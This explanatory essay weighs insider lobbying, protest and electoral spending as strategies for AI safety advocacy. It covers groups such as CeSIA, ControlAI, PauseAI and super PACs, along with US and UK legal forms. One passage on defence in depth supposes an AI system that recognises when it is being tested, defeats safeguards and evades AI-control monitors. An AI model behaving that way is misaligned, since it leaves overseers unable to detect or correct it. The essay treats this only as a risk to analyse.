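# Whether AI Safety Advocacy Should Combine Protest, Insider Lobbying and Electoral Work

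## Protest, insider lobbying and electoral work: what they are and who does them

AI safety advocates try to get governments and companies to act on the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. Some worry mainly about misuse or lost jobs, others about extinction risk, the possibility that advanced AI kills all or nearly all humans. They usually focus on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems, built by a handful of companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Advocates lobby inside political institutions, protest and campaign in public, and since 2025 have also spent heavily on elections. They disagree about how much of each to do.

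The mission of the Center for AI Policy, a small Washington group, was to "directly convince Congress to pass strong AI safety legislation", according to its executive director, Jason Green-Lowe. In 2025 he wrote that the field's traditional donors would no longer fund the centre. He said it would close within 30 days without new money, and he expected the closure to damage its relationships with Congress.

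Suppose a donor gave an AI safety group $1 million for one year to get a frontier AI law passed. The money would pay for a few staff who know the relevant committees and can draft a bill. It would also pay for a good deal of protest. PauseAI, a protest and campaigning network active in more than 15 countries, cost under $600,000 in total over three years, according to da Rui and Fournes in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*. The same sum would cover little electoral work. One super PAC spent $877,000 on advertisements for a single candidate in a Montana congressional primary, according to the Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026).

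### What each strategy offers a politician

Insider lobbying means seeking change through an institution's own channels, such as briefings, memos, consultations and jobs in government. A legislator with a small staff and dozens of other issues gets a clear account of the problem and perhaps a clause she can put into a bill. In return, the advocate gets access, which means being able to meet decision-makers repeatedly. A second meeting is harder to get than the first, so people who work this way are very careful about their reputations.

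The outside game means pressing an institution from outside, through protest, media campaigns and public mobilisation. Its practitioners try to raise an issue's salience, which is how much weight people give it when they vote or judge a politician. Many people can share an opinion on an issue without giving it much weight. The Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026) noted a Pew survey in which 58% of US adults feared the government would not go far enough in regulating AI, but that figure does not measure whether any voter would punish a senator for doing nothing.

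Electoral work means spending money or organising voters to help or defeat candidates because of their position on AI. The current model comes from Fairshake, a cryptocurrency group active in the 2024 elections. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes the method as building a very large fund, punishing candidates who favour unwelcome regulation and rewarding friends in both parties. The advertisements need not mention the issue. Leading the Future, the main industry-backed group, planned to talk about the economy and immigration because voters care about those.

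### Where the inside game shades into the outside game

Much advocacy falls between clear inside work, such as a confidential memo to a minister, and clear outside work, such as a blockade.

ControlAI, a British-based group that campaigns against superintelligence (AI more intelligent than all of humanity combined), both lobbies lawmakers and seeks publicity. It organises no demonstrations, and Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* describes its strategy as closer to an inside game, but in 2023 it hired a blimp to fly over the UK government's AI Safety Summit. Under ControlAI's *The Direct Institutional Plan*, staff explain the risk to legislators and then try to persuade them to take a stand on specific policies. In less than three months of a UK pilot, more than 20 parliamentarians from several parties publicly backed the campaign. By ControlAI's count, that was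 over a third of the lawmakers it had briefed. The meetings may be private, but the group can show MPs' signatures to other MPs and the press.

The overlap also runs the other way, so the labels fit actions better than organisations. In 2025 PauseAI and Encode Justice, a youth-founded advocacy group now called Encode, ran phone banks against a proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws, according to *Overview of recent international demonstrations against AI*. Ringing a senator's office is a very ordinary channel, but it becomes pressure when hundreds of people do it on the same day. At PauseCon 2026, a PauseAI gathering, participants made protest signs, trained in lobbying, held meetings and then demonstrated, as *Reflections on PauseCon 2026* recounts.

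### Tactics and demands

How a group campaigns is separate from what it campaigns for. The specific policy an advocate requests is called the ask, and asks range from incident reporting to a moratorium. The best-known large ask is a pause, which is a halt to the development of more capable frontier AI. A pause may be unilateral, with one country or company stopping alone; conditional, taking effect only if rivals also stop or a stated danger appears; or set by a treaty that binds many countries at once.

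PauseAI wants the treaty and rejects the unilateral version. It pursues this radical demand by moderate means. Its rules forbid illegal activity, and da Rui and Fournes say its marches are meant to show how many people care and how seriously, not to make the group look rebellious. According to PauseAI, the founders of Stop AI left because PauseAI's leaders would not let them take illegal direct action. Stop AI's original slogan was "No AGI", where AGI is artificial general intelligence, a system that can match people across most kinds of mental work. In February 2025, police arrested three Stop AI protesters who had blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices, Transformer reported.

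ControlAI's demands are nearly as far-reaching as either group's, but it makes them in meetings. It wants governments to ban the deliberate development of superintelligence, prohibit automated AI research and license advanced AI. Humans First, a conservative group that holds rallies, has asked for less, and its request is one a Washington think tank might make. Its chair, Amy Kremer, signed a letter urging President Trump to have the government test and approve the most powerful models before release, which Axios covered in *60+ MAGA allies tell Trump to vet AI before release* (2026).

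Disputes about method get muddled when people confuse asks with tactics. The argument that a demand for a pause makes licensing look reasonable is about asks and the Overton window, which is the range of policies that mainstream politicians can support without being thought extreme. The argument that blockades discredit quieter colleagues is usually about tactics. A movement's more extreme groups can raise or lower support for its moderate ones, which social scientists call the radical flank effect. According to Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, Anton Leicht, a researcher who opposes building a popular AI safety movement, expects such a movement to end in capture. Movement capture happens when the more popular aims of people who join a movement displace its original aim.

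### The legal forms

American tax law strongly influences which strategies a group can fund. A 501(c)(3) charity can offer its donors a tax deduction, but it may not support or oppose any candidate, and it may lobby only within limits. If it chooses the numerical test, it may spend 20% of the first $500,000 of its yearly budget on lobbying and 15% of the next $500,000, with lower percentages after that and a total cap of $1 million. It may use at most a quarter of its lobbying allowance to urge the public to press legislators. A charity with a $1 million budget could therefore spend up to $175,000 on lobbying, including at most $43,750 on these public appeals. The cap doesn't apply to research or to lawful rallies that take no position on particular legislation.

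A 501(c)(4), or social welfare organisation, may lobby without limit, though its donors get no tax deduction. It may also support or oppose candidates, provided this is not its primary activity. Under most interpretations of the rule, the limit is half of the group's spending, according to Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections*. The group does not have to publish its donors' names, and American reporters call political money from unnamed donors "dark money".

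A super PAC is a committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate that spending with candidates. It must name its donors, but if one of them is a 501(c)(4), that group's own donors stay hidden.

Large operations combine these forms. Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI regulation, is a 501(c)(4) linked to three PACs, one for Republicans, one for Democrats and one for both, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) reported that Leading the Future began as a super PAC and then added Build American AI, which runs policy advertisements. Donors can add further restrictions. Anthropic (2026) gave Public First Action $40 million in two instalments on the condition that none of it be used to influence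 any candidate's election. The group's fundraising totals therefore overstate what it can spend on campaigns.

Groups that organize civil disobedience may have trouble qualifying as either a 501(c)(3) or a 501(c)(4) non-profit. In a 1975 ruling, the Internal Revenue Service refused both statuses to a peace group that urged people at its protests to break local ordinances.

British law restricts electoral spending much more tightly. A charity in England and Wales may campaign for a change in the law if the change serves its charitable purpose. The Charity Commission, which regulates charities there, does not let it exist for a political purpose or support a party or candidate. A group can avoid those limits by remaining an ordinary non-profit company, but it then forgoes charities' tax reliefs. Before a general election, both charities and companies must register with the Electoral Commission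 if they spend above a set threshold on campaigning that could sway voters, and the law caps their spending. The cap rules out anything like a super PAC, so a British group with money to spend will probably use it for lobbying Parliament, advertising or protest.

### The main organisations

| Organisation | Main strategy | Main demand | Legal form | Main known funders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PauseAI | Lawful protest, local organising | Pause by treaty | Federation of national groups; PauseAI US is separate | Donations |
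| Stop AI | Civil disobedience | No AGI | – | – |
| Stop the AI Race | Marches to company offices | Pledges from company heads to pause if rivals do | – | – |
| Pull the Plug | Street protest in the UK | – | – | – |
| ControlAI | Briefings to lawmakers, advertising | Ban on developing superintelligence; licensing | Non-profit; offshoot of the AI startup Conjecture | – |
| MIRI (Machine Intelligence Research Institute) | Policy proposals, briefings, public argument | International halt to superintelligence development | 501(c)(3) | Individual donors and foundations |
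| CeSIA (French Center for AI Safety) | Work with officials and experts, public education | International "red lines" for AI | French non-profit association | – |
| Encode | Lobbying on bills, phone banks | Safety laws; no federal override of state laws | Non-profit | – |
| Humans First | Rallies, meetings with lawmakers | Government approval of powerful models before release; opposition to data centres | Non-profit, incorporated in California | Start-up loan from the Center for AI Safety |
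| Public First Action | Electoral work, public education | Stronger safeguards and oversight | 501(c)(4) with three PACs | Anthropic ($40 million, none of it for elections); undisclosed donors |
| Guardrails Alliance | Electoral work | Stronger AI rules | Super PAC | Tech employees, labour unions, parents |
| Leading the Future (industry-backed opponent) | Electoral work, policy advertising | One national framework in place of state laws | Super PAC with an advocacy arm | Andreessen Horowitz; Greg and Anna Brockman |

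Leading the Future is in effect demanding federal preemption, a national law or moratorium that overrides state AI laws. Its spokesman describes the aim as a "smart national regulatory framework". The group had raised more than $140 million by October 2026, according to *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates* (Curi, 2026).

The details in the last column have caused as much trouble as any tactic. Staff of the Center for AI Safety, a research and policy non-profit, incorporated what became Humans First in January 2026, and the centre lent it money that the group had not repaid by that summer. Humans First began as a nonpartisan body with a left wing and a right wing, then became purely conservative in April. Pro-industry critics on the right call it astroturfing, which means presenting an organised, funded campaign as spontaneous public feeling. Kremer denies this.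 Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI* describes more than 30 demonstrators at a July protest against a data centre in New Jersey. Those interviewed knew little about Humans First beyond its name, so their anger evidently did not depend on who had paid to set up the national group.

Money has embarrassed the industry's side too. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, told staff in a message that Leading the Future "keeps reflecting on the company", according to the New York Times, as quoted in Common Dreams' *'Stand With the People'*. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reports that he and his wife had given the group $25 million and that he dropped a planned second gift of the same size.

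### From private influence to open campaigning

Before 2023, people in AI safety worked mostly behind the scenes, in AI companies, government posts and think tanks, but this changed over about three years.

- 2023: In March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale technological risks, published an open letter calling for a pause. The Dutch entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI, and ControlAI started the same year. The inside game was also producing results. President Biden signed an executive order on AI in October, and the UK set up a state institute to test frontier models.
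- 2024: The EU adopted its AI Act, with testing and transparency rules that safety advocates had championed. Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter founded Stop AI.
- 2025: President Trump rescinded Biden's order. In June about 60 volunteers met in London for the first PauseCon, according to *One year of PauseAI UK*. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip the moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Leading the Future launched in August with over $100 million, and its opponents set up the Public First network some months later. In September activists went on hunger strike outside AI companies' offices.
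- January to March 2026: Vael Gates founded Humans in Control, a grassroots group that wants AI safeguards to matter in the 2028 election, as *Announcing Humans in Control* explains. The Future of Life Institute paid for an $8 million advertising campaign, the subject of Combs (2026), in *'Protect what's human'*. Anthropic made its first gift to Public First Action. In March conservative, progressive and civil society groups issued a joint set of principles, which Hardin (2026), in *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human*, announced for the institute.
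- June to October 2026: Guardrails Alliance launched with $5 million, according to The Next Web's *A $5M tech-worker PAC is taking on Big Tech’s $100M war chest* (2026). In October it bought its first general-election advertisements, against two Republicans and a Democrat whom Leading the Future had backed.

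## The case for working inside institutions

Charbel-Raphael (2026), in *The invisible side of AI governance*, thinks AI safety advocates neglect government work. He co-founded the French centre CeSIA and moved from technical safety to policy two years before writing the piece. At first he found government work alien and slightly distasteful. Few people who follow AI policy could say who persuaded Rishi Sunak, as UK prime minister, to take AI risk seriously, or who got rules for general-purpose models into the EU's AI Act. Charbel-Raphael asks readers a long list of such questions and admits that he doesn't know the answers to many of them.

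He argues that most of the work that shapes AI policy happens out of sight. He guesses that perhaps 90% of policy work in administrations is unseen, and puts the share at CeSIA, which he is in a position to know, at 70%. Much of CeSIA's unseen work consists of private memos and letters, each written for a single policymaker. A few executive officials make most of the decisions that matter, and they listen to people who have been useful to them before. A memo that reaches the five people able to act on it may therefore achieve more than a paper at a leading machine-learning conference.

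Public communication rarely reaches these officials. The senior European policymakers he works with don't treat Twitter as a serious source. CeSIA studied its own LinkedIn posts and found that the great majority of likes came from people already in the field, and that only direct messages had reached policymakers.

He also thinks campaigners for a moratorium overlook modest demands, such as transparency rules or mandatory incident reporting, which have a serious chance of becoming law. He is not sure that officials still need outsiders to alarm them. He thinks Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, alarmed them more than any open letter did, but he acknowledges that officials who now worry about cyberattacks have not begun to worry about engineered pandemics or loss of control.

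### How a stranger becomes an advisor

Charbel-Raphael describes three ways an advocate can behave in a meeting with an official. In the bluntest, which he calls "the bazooka", the advocate arrives with prepared talking points, assumes she will get only one chance, and delivers her message regardless of what the official needs. He worked this way himself when he started. The "useful assistant" listens, finds out what the official is working on that month and helps with it, even if it isn't closely related to her own cause. The trusted advisor is someone the official calls for an opinion.

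Suppose an advocate who worries about loss of control meets a ministerial aide who is preparing for a summit and needs a paragraph on child safety. She could give him a briefing on extinction risk anyway. Or she could write the paragraph and introduce him to a researcher he ought to know. She might also point out that a phrase he likes already appears in a G7 document, so his minister can repeat it without political risk. Two months later, he receives a draft on dangerous model capabilities and calls her. She can now raise her concerns about loss of control with someone who has reason to believe her.

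The method is slow, and an advocate who expects dangerous AI within a few years may feel she can't spend months working on other people's paragraphs. Charbel-Raphael answers that newcomers who cite short timelines as a reason to hurry tend to ruin the relationship and end up with no time at all. His evidence is his own experience in Paris and in international forums, which is worth something but can't show how many officials would have responded well to a blunt first meeting.

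An advocate can also let somebody else deliver the blunt warning. AI Safety Connect, a group that runs large side events at the international AI summits, has arranged for officials to meet Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks catastrophe from AI is almost certain. Charbel-Raphael says some policymakers left shaken.

### Four officials or 650 MPs

Charbel-Raphael thinks that perhaps three or four people in an executive branch matter for AI policy, and that they all know one another. If an advocate ruins her standing with one of four, she loses a quarter of her access. If she quarrels with one of the 650 MPs in the House of Commons, she loses about 0.15% of her access there.

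The case for caution depends on the small number of officials as well as on these percentages. Suppose every blunt meeting has a 10% chance of ending the relationship. On average, she will then lose a tenth of the people she meets in either place. If she briefs 140 MPs and loses 14, she still has 510 others to approach, with a better briefing than she started with. But if she briefs four officials, she has a 34% chance of losing at least one of them (1 − 0.9⁴), and there is no fifth to try. If an offended official would warn the other three, she has a 34% chance of losing all four.

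French and British institutions differ in this respect. Charbel-Raphael describes the French president as nearly a king, because voters elect him directly and he appoints a prime minister who usually isn't a member of parliament. The president's office sets the broad direction, including the shape of international summits. The prime minister's office and a few ministries decide what the French AI safety institute works on, what France puts on the G7 agenda and which changes to EU law it supports. The French parliament has less to do because the EU has already legislated on AI. In Britain, the prime minister comes from the legislature, backbenchers can force the government to act, and an MP whom an advocate briefs this year may be a minister next year, so ControlAI's campaign of briefing legislators makes sense there. Charbel-Raphael leans against copying it in France, where he thinks talking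 to two or three people is a better use of time than persuading a parliament. He says that with three times the staff, he would happily assign a third of them to such a campaign.

The UK's main AI safety achievement is its state testing institute, which ministers set up without needing Parliament to vote on a bill. An advocate who lobbied only MPs would have missed the chance to influence it.

The executive matters even more outside national politics, because there is no world parliament. Diplomats and civil servants run the AI discussions at the UN, the G7 and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that maintains many international standards. Laws also depend on the people who enforce them. The AI Act's effect will depend on how well the EU's AI Office does its job and on whether a commissioner will fine American companies during a geopolitical crisis. The Act doesn't cover military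 systems or models that a company uses only internally.

Charbel-Raphael says he has no experience of the United States, but he thinks finding one sensible legislator can work well there. Power over AI security, at least, seems to be concentrated there too. Horizon Launchpad's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government* puts the White House at the centre of the federal response. Horizon, which published it, places technically trained people in government and has just opened a new fellowship for AI security. GovAI, a British research institute that describes its mission as helping decision-makers, plans a larger presence in Washington, according to its *Annual Report 2025*.

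### What insiders say they have won

Charbel-Raphael lists more than a dozen outcomes that he thinks came from work behind closed doors. He says that CeSIA was not present for most of this work and that he offers the list to show that such work exists. A colleague objected that public pressure may have created the conditions in which insiders could push at all. He partly agrees, saying that coverage in the English-language press opened many doors, though "someone still had to walk through them."

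**The 2023 US executive order.** GZERO Media's *Did the US steal the UK's AI thunder* explains that President Biden used the Defense Production Act, which gives presidents emergency powers over industry, to make companies working on advanced models notify the government and share their safety testing. The fullest account of insider influence on the order comes from an opponent, Senator Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee. In September 2024 he wrote to the RAND Corporation, a large research institute, accusing it of an "outsized role" in the drafting. He cited a Politico report that RAND staff had supplied substantial written drafts, particularly for the section on safety testing. RAND's spokesman had said only that it gave initial recommendations for some provisions.

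Cruz added that the order contained all six recommendations that a RAND official had made to Congress about six weeks before Biden signed it. Both texts are public, so readers can check this claim. The overlap shows that RAND and the White House agreed, but not who persuaded whom. Several leading companies had already promised similar disclosures that summer. Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff who ran Biden's AI strategy, had also invited in Tristan Harris and colleagues from the Center for Humane Technology, a critic of the tech industry, according to *The Man Behind Biden's Sweeping AI Order*. RAND very probably shaped the text, but the order might well have existed without RAND.

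President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, after it had been in force for less than 15 months. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) cancelled 78 actions, including the order.

**The UK AI Security Institute.** Charbel-Raphael asks who convinced Sunak and who made the institute what it is, implying that insiders did, but names nobody, so an outsider can't check. Sunak's interest may also have been political. His party was far behind in the polls, and an analyst told GZERO Media (2023) that he needed his AI summit to project success at home. Both accounts may be true, since a politician is easier to persuade when the policy also helps him. The institute has proved much more durable than Biden's order. The Labour government elected in July 2024 kept it and changed "Safety" in its name to "Security". Other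 countries have followed. In June 2026 Germany's National Security Council decided to set up its own institute, carrying out a commitment from the 2024 Seoul summit, LawAI (2026) reported.

Charbel-Raphael credits people he does not name with getting rules for general-purpose models into the EU AI Act. He also says the rules would not exist without the European Parliament, which makes this at least as much a legislative victory as an executive one. The rules have applied since August 2025, but in July 2026, according to the National Law Review, the EU postponed the Act's duties on high-risk uses to December 2027 and August 2028.

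The code of practice sets out how companies can comply with the rules for general-purpose models. Charbel-Raphael says that the AI Office first planned to draft it with industry alone, and that somebody then got civil society included. There is a public record of civil society's participation, but not of the private persuasion behind it. The code is still in place, but companies choose whether to sign it, so its effect depends on the enforcement discussed above.

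The Hiroshima reporting framework is a questionnaire for AI companies, begun by the G7 and run under the OECD, and the companies' answers are public. CeSIA's Charbel-Raphael says the organization made sure that the questions covered whistleblower protection and the thresholds at which severe risks become unreasonable. A reader can look for those questions in the published framework but can't tell from it who proposed them. The framework was active in July 2026, and I know of no repeal. It requires companies to do little more than describe their practices, though critics can quote what they say.

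CeSIA also says it wrote a section on dangerous AI behaviour for a UNESCO report on red lines, after finding that the draft covered only dangerous uses. That section was still awaiting publication in July 2026.

### Where the case is weakest

Biden's order shows how quickly an executive win can disappear. In April 2024, RAND researchers warned that a new president could overturn it and suggested that Congress consider something more permanent, according to Cruz's letter to RAND. Advocates also lost their contacts in the administration. Pirate Wires' *Biden's AI policy team* reports that most of Biden's leading AI officials left for universities and think tanks, and some for the industry. Charbel-Raphael accepts that such access probably disappears on election day and that legislatures and public pressure last longer. He says that much of CeSIA's international strategy will have to wait if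 Washington refuses to engage through the end of 2028. He concludes that whoever can get into the White House should make that a priority.

Other people can lobby the White House too, and when a few people make decisions in private, that lobbying can quickly undo safety advocates' long work. On 21 May 2026, Trump rejected an order on AI security hours before he was due to sign it, reportedly after his former AI czar David Sacks raised concerns, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Kahn's *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (2026) names Sacks and Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, as key figures in the lobbying. Trump signed a scaled-back version on 2 June. According to the House Republican Policy Committee's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), it directs agencies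 to develop security standards and ways of evaluating advanced AI. The review of new models is voluntary, and the law firm Pillsbury notes that the order expressly creates no mandatory licensing.

Placing allies in government can damage credibility. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) used released records to show how Jason Matheny, then a White House official and later RAND's chief executive, brought in Benjamin Buchanan from the Georgetown think tank that Matheny had founded. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary, and the government reimbursed the university. Critics saw a conflict of interest because the think tank's main donor had also invested in Anthropic. Buchanan replied that he had followed every ethics rule and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff, and he pointed out that Trump had used the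 same hiring law. The records don't show that a donor dictated policy, but even an ordinary secondment can look improper when reporters uncover it four years later.

Private work also gets very little correction from outside. Critics will tell a campaigner if she publishes a bad argument, but an official who gets a bad memo from an insider may just stop replying, and other groups may lose access without learning why. *Big Picture AI Safety*, based on interviews with 17 experts in 2023 and early 2024, found that insularity and a past neglect of policy were among the AI safety field's mistakes they named most often. Charbel-Raphael told a reader who raised this problem that most of his advice is about avoiding clumsy interventions, and that CeSIA consults people with more political experience. That should improve the memos, but it won't show CeSIA which of them failed.

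A trusted advisor is also tempted to say what the official wants to hear. Charbel-Raphael says that an advocate must at some point explain the real risks or become a sycophant. CeSIA took the page about risks off its website to look more institutional, which he later called an error. The temptation may be stronger because one of his main measures of success is how often official documents cite CeSIA's recommendations. Gabriel Alfour of ControlAI objects that officials cite language they already find acceptable, so a high count may mean that the institution has changed the advocate. Charbel-Raphael takes this objection seriously and doesn't claim to have refuted it. The Hiroshima questions are a partial answer, because by his account nobody had considered them before CeSIA proposed them, but they were still well inside the Overton window.

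The last difficulty is that the safeguards insiders win may all fail for the same reason. Insiders tend to add one measure at a time, such as an evaluation, an audit or a reporting duty, and expect each to catch what the others miss. Safety engineers call this defence in depth, or the Swiss cheese model, because the holes in one slice rarely line up with the holes in the next. If five safeguards each fail 20% of the time and their failures are independent, the chance that all five fail together is about 1 in 3,000 (0.2⁵). But if there is a 10% chance that an AI system can plan far ahead and recognise when people are testing it, and this ability defeats all five safeguards, the chance of total failure is at least 1 in 10, however many similar safeguards insiders add.

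Charbel-Raphael raises this problem himself. He replies that governance measures fail for different reasons: an audit regime may fail for political reasons, a deployment threshold for technical ones, and a liability rule may be defeated in court. He is less confident about technical safeguards, and he concedes that governance partly relies on them. His best defence is AI control, a set of methods for monitoring and restricting a model on the assumption that it may be working against its overseers. Control might catch a model doing this and give politicians a reason to do more. But a system capable enough to defeat the other safeguards might also evade the monitors, so this reply works best for AI that is already dangerous but can't yet avoid detection.

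## The case for protest and public pressure

An official may agree with everything in an advocate's memo and still do nothing, because acting would use up political capital and few voters would notice if she didn't act. PauseAI's leaders say they saw this in Brussels in February 2026, when Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, agreed with them but asked for more public support. People who favour protest think this happens often and that better memos won't fix it.

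Holly Elmore, who came to AI from animal advocacy and later led PauseAI US, set out an early and detailed case for protest and public pressure in 2023. She wanted an indefinite global pause on frontier AI. She argued that the public already favoured restraint, that politicians respond to demand they can see, that AI safety insiders had neglected the public, and that a pause was simple enough to campaign on.

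### Elmore's argument

She relied on American polls for the public's views. In August 2023 the AI Policy Institute and YouGov found that 76% of adults worried about extinction risk from AI and that 82% did not trust technology executives to regulate themselves. Earlier that year YouGov had found that 58% to 61% supported pausing AI research, depending on the wording, though the research group Rethink Priorities got only 51% when it repeated the poll.

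Later polling, such as the Pew survey described earlier, supports her claim. Most Americans choose the cautious answer in polls, but none of these figures measures how important the issue is to them. One PauseAI volunteer who hands out flyers expects a quarter to a half of the people he meets to be open to discussing extinction risk. He says most of the others pay more attention to unemployment, military uses or deepfakes. This is only one activist's impression, but it suggests that worry about AI is much more common than worry about extinction.

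Polls can't show whether politicians respond to visible demand. Elmore argued that they do, citing the campaigns against slavery and for women's votes, and the temperance movement that won Prohibition, though she admitted that it is hard to prove what caused such changes. These campaigns all succeeded, so a fair test would also have to include movements that protested for years and failed.

Maxime Fournes, PauseAI's chief executive, argues that a large, respectable crowd makes it less risky for a politician to warn about extinction before her colleagues do. He compares her to a fund manager, having worked in finance himself. A manager who loses money alongside all his rivals keeps his clients, but one who loses it alone goes broke. The crowd lowers the politician's risk because she is no longer speaking alone.

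Elmore's complaint about insiders was easy to defend in 2023. She argued that only quiet work could succeed before ChatGPT appeared, because most people thought of AI risk as science fiction. Public opinion then shifted, but the field carried on as before. She also thought that inside work confused people, because they don't expect someone who believes a technology could kill everyone to help build it. Researchers who relied on AI companies for salaries or access to models might also criticise them less. By 2026 the charge that the field neglected the public was weaker, since the Future of Life Institute alone had spent $8 million on advertising. But advertising doesn't organise people, and PauseAI had spent less than a tenth of that sum in three years.

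Elmore argued for the word "pause" partly because someone who only half understands "pause AI" will still want less frontier development. A campaigner who says "align AI" has to explain alignment (making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend), and a listener may conclude that the companies need more money for research. "Regulate AI" could mean almost any rule, including one that the industry wrote. Elmore also hoped that demanding a pause would shift the burden of proof to companies, which would have to show their systems were safe before building them. She left the drafting of laws to others.

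Rob Miles, who makes YouTube videos about AI safety, was less comfortable with slogans. He took a sign that read "Careful Now" to a protest at Meta's San Francisco building in September 2023, because he could think of little else short that he fully believed. In *Holly Elmore and Rob Miles dialogue on AI Safety Advocacy*, he said it felt almost dishonest to shout for a policy that he thought had at least a 20% chance of making things worse. Elmore replied that passers-by absorb a more general message, that AI is dangerous and people could choose not to build it. Miles eventually accepted that a pause would be better than no pause, but he still doubted that campaigning for one would improve matters, because political campaigners get so little feedback on whether they are helping. Elmore had no good answer to that doubt, and the later polls don't resolve it.

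The word "pause" has also turned out to be less definite than Elmore hoped. She told Miles that she meant to pause deployment as well as development. Michaël Trazzi, a former AI researcher who organises marches in San Francisco, wants to halt only the training of more powerful models and leave existing ones in use, according to Hindustan Times' *Over 200 protesters march to OpenAI, Google DeepMind offices demanding AI regulation*. His plan would move researchers to narrower applications and safety work. Elmore acknowledged that if governments cap computing power while algorithms keep improving, the first large training run after the pause could produce a sudden jump in ability. She thought governments could reduce that danger by raising the cap on a fixed schedule. The ambiguity makes it easier to gather a crowd, but a legislator who wants to help will have to choose between these versions.

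### The hunger strikes and the conditional pause

In September 2025 Guido Reichstadter of Stop AI went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's offices in San Francisco, and Trazzi did the same outside Google DeepMind's in London. Trazzi demanded a freeze on AI development, according to Financial Express' *'Stop AI Race'* (2026), which covered a later protest of his. The sociologist Charles Tilly thought politicians judge a movement by its worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment. A hunger striker can show commitment when the movement lacks numbers. But a hunger strike can't last long, and neither company froze its AI development.

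In 2026 Trazzi led a campaign called Stop the AI Race, whose only demand is that the head of every major AI company publicly promise to pause frontier development if every other major company in the world credibly does the same.

Suppose a chief executive says he would like to slow down but can't, because his rivals would overtake him. The conditional promise that protesters demand would require almost nothing of him when he signs it, because he wouldn't have to stop until his rivals did. Signing would remove one of his rivals' excuses for continuing, and if he refuses, protesters can fairly ask whether he ever wanted to slow down.

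The promise has no effect until every company signs, including companies in China, whose offices are out of reach for protesters in Mission Bay. Making the promise "credibly" is also a large problem, because somebody would have to check that no company was secretly training a new model. Trazzi's campaign wants an international agreement that covers Chinese models too, so the promise is best understood as a first step that a company can take without waiting for a government.

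### What the targets did

Financial Express reported in July that the companies had not directly responded to the group's demands. The closest thing to a response came in January, when a Bloomberg journalist asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, about a collective pause and he said "I think so." This was about four months after the hunger strike outside his company's office and two months before Trazzi's first march of the year. The hunger strike may have helped prompt the question, but there is no evidence in the record of a connection. His remark also falls well short of the public commitment the marchers want.

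Elmore's comparison with animal advocacy suggests why the executives could stay silent. The Humane League, an American animal charity, persuades food companies to treat animals better and also holds protests. A food company signs when it expects refusing to hurt its business more. A few hundred people outside an office for an afternoon don't threaten OpenAI's business in a comparable way. Trazzi may also have made signing less attractive in July, when he led the crowd in chanting expletives about Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, two of the executives whose promises he wanted.

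Employees are a more promising target, because companies find good researchers hard to replace and the public listens when one leaves in alarm. Africanews' *Protesters target OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco over AI safety fears* (2026) reports that on 17 September 2026 marchers called on staff at both companies to quit and press for international limits. People who worked in AI had already joined the July march.

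The clearest example of influence that month was a researcher drawing people to the protest movement. Jacob Coxon had just left Anthropic with a public warning that AI could kill everyone. *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026) reports that tens of thousands of people then signed up to PauseAI UK within days. PauseAI UK's director, Joseph Miller, gave Coxon much of the credit. News about AI agents hacking companies had also alarmed people, so neither Coxon nor PauseAI can take credit for all the sign-ups.

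Protesters have also taken their demands to governments. PauseAI UK demonstrated outside Downing Street in September, and the San Francisco march that month ended at City Hall, where the crowd asked the mayor and the Board of Supervisors to declare a local AI emergency. A city can't sign a treaty, so the declaration would have been mainly publicity. The responses PauseAI can cite from legislators were mostly to its letters and conferences. About 60 British politicians, for example, signed its open letter to Hassabis. These responses show that a protest group can get legislators' attention, but they don't show that its marches helped.

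Journalists have been the most responsive to protests. The BBC and MIT Technology Review covered a London march in February 2026, and PauseAI says other newspapers used photographs of its placards to illustrate general stories about public worry over AI. A crowd with signs gives editors a way to illustrate an abstract fear. Organisers have less control over what the coverage emphasises. Financial Express put layoffs in its headline about the July march, and Africanews reported that participants in September also worried about data centres' energy use.

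A protest also changes the people who attend it. Miller and the organiser were the only protesters at PauseAI UK's first protest, outside Google DeepMind in 2023, and Miller now runs the group. Aleesa Carbo, an AI researcher who marched in San Francisco in July, told the San Francisco Chronicle that demonstrations might not be enough by themselves but could lead people to contact their representatives.

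PauseAI takes this effect into account in its planning. Its leaders cite a 1986 study by the sociologist Doug McAdam of Freedom Summer, the dangerous 1964 campaign to register Black voters in Mississippi. All the applicants believed in the cause, but those who went were more likely than those who withdrew to know other participants and to have organised before. If AI protest works the same way, a march of only forty people may be more valuable than it looks, because it introduces them to one another.

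### How large the protests have been

PauseAI organised the London march in February 2026 with Pull the Plug, a group that Harry Atkinson and Frieda Lurken had started late in 2025. Atkinson used to work on film stories, and Lurken had helped to found the climate group Extinction Rebellion. Pull the Plug wants legally binding citizens' assemblies to decide how AI should develop. The crowd walked past the offices of OpenAI, Meta and Google, then sat down in small groups to discuss their fears. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* put the peak attendance at about 300. Pull the Plug counted 500 over the whole day.

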